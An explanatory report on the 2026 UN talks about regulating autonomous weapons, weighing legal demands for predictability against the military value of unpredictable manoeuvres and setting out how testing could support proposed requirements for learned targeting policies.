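Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding agreement that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Committee repeated this call in November. Other participants also favour combining bans with restrictions. At the September session, Switzerland made this two-tier structure one of its criteria for judging the draft text, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*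 (2026).

That draft, which a group of government experts had worked on for three years, included provisions to make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to keep these provisions, but they were removed on the last night of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted on 5 September contained none of the four terms, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening it. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also draws on the Washington Post, adds that the two delegations got negotiators to remove a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike.

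The adopted text still affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts systems that cannot comply, but it is not binding. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, Washington wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, and both countries prefer national guidelines to international law.

At the convention's review conference in November, nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. The conference compromised on 21 November, giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross committee called this a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution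 calling for negotiations.

### Predictable effects and surprising manoeuvres

The case for strict predictability rests on what the laws of war require of a commander. Before an attack, the commander has to distinguish civilians from combatants, judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and take feasible precautions. But as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot judge whether the harm would be excessive. It also becomes hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards, since the commander can truthfully say that nobody expected the result.

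Soldiers have never been able to predict everything their weapons do. An artillery crew does not know where each shell will land, but it knows from test firings how widely the shells scatter, and it can decide not to fire if a school is inside that area. A learned policy could meet the same standard if its spread of outcomes were well measured, but not if it occasionally did something of unknown severity, even if it hit the right target more often on average.

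The military case for some unpredictability is that an enemy who can predict a weapon can defeat it. Suppose an aircraft under attack can break left or right, and the attacker hits it only by guessing correctly. If the aircraft always breaks left, it will be hit every time once the attacker notices. Choosing left or right at random with equal probability limits the hit rate to half, however long the attacker studies the aircraft, and no other rule guarantees a lower rate. A frozen policy copied across a fleet is especially vulnerable to such study. New tactics are valuable for the same reason, and training by trial and error is partly meant to find them.

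American officials have argued publicly for autonomy mainly on other grounds. A revision of US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved without announcement in April 2026, states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of the document. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

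The arguments for predictability and for surprise largely concern different things. An aircraft that breaks left or right at random is unpredictable to its attacker, but its commander knows the rule, the odds and the area in which it will fly. A rule that limits which targets a weapon may attack, where and for how long would still let it manoeuvre unexpectedly. If a ban on unpredictable weapons were interpreted this way, it would restrict an air force less than opponents of the ban may fear. A ban on every movement that an observer could not forecast would rule out almost any learned policy, and some missiles that weave on purpose.

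The separation is not complete. An enemy who knows that a weapon will never fire near a hospital can park beside one, although human pilots have the same problem. A new tactic may also have effects that the side using it has not measured. If the tactic surprises the commander too, the commander can't judge the danger to nearby civilians or friendly aircraft. This is a good reason to look for new tactics in simulation and approve them before use, which gives up some novelty but need not warn the enemy.

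### What testers can deliver

Some of the directive's requirements are much easier to support with evidence than others.

| Requirement | Evidence that could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a set time and area, or stop | A separate system that enforces the limits | It relies on accurate sensors |
| Function as anticipated in realistic conditions | Many independent trials of one version | Real trials are slow and few |
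| Withstand an adversary who adapts | A search by opponents trained against the policy | A better opponent may exist |
| Preserve safety features after a software change | Automated retesting in a simulator | The simulator may omit the cause of the failure |
| Keep unintended engagements at an acceptable level | A count of failures, set against a numerical limit | The directive states no limit |

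Engineers can build in limits on time and area and check them separately from the policy, so these limits don't require a long test record. The policy's choice of targets does. If officials accepted one unintended engagement in 1,000, showing that a single version met that standard would take almost 3,000 realistic, independent trials without an unintended engagement. A directed search could find dangerous situations much faster, but its estimate of how often they occur would depend on the accuracy of the simulator and of the assumptions about what an enemy will do.

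Officials could fairly reply that they combine simulation, flight tests, engineering analysis and experience with similar weapons, and that no new aircraft flies thousands of combat trials before it enters service. But engineers can usually explain why a conventional system that works at two speeds will also work at a speed in between. They have much weaker grounds for filling the gaps between tests of a learned policy, so the same number of trials supports less confidence in it.

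The requirement for rapid reprogramming also makes it harder to build a long test record, although a fault found in combat does need a quick repair. If a test range can manage 30 realistic engagements a month and the developer issues a retrained policy every month, each version is tested only 30 times. Even if no version ever fails, each one's record on its own could not rule out a failure rate of 9 per cent.
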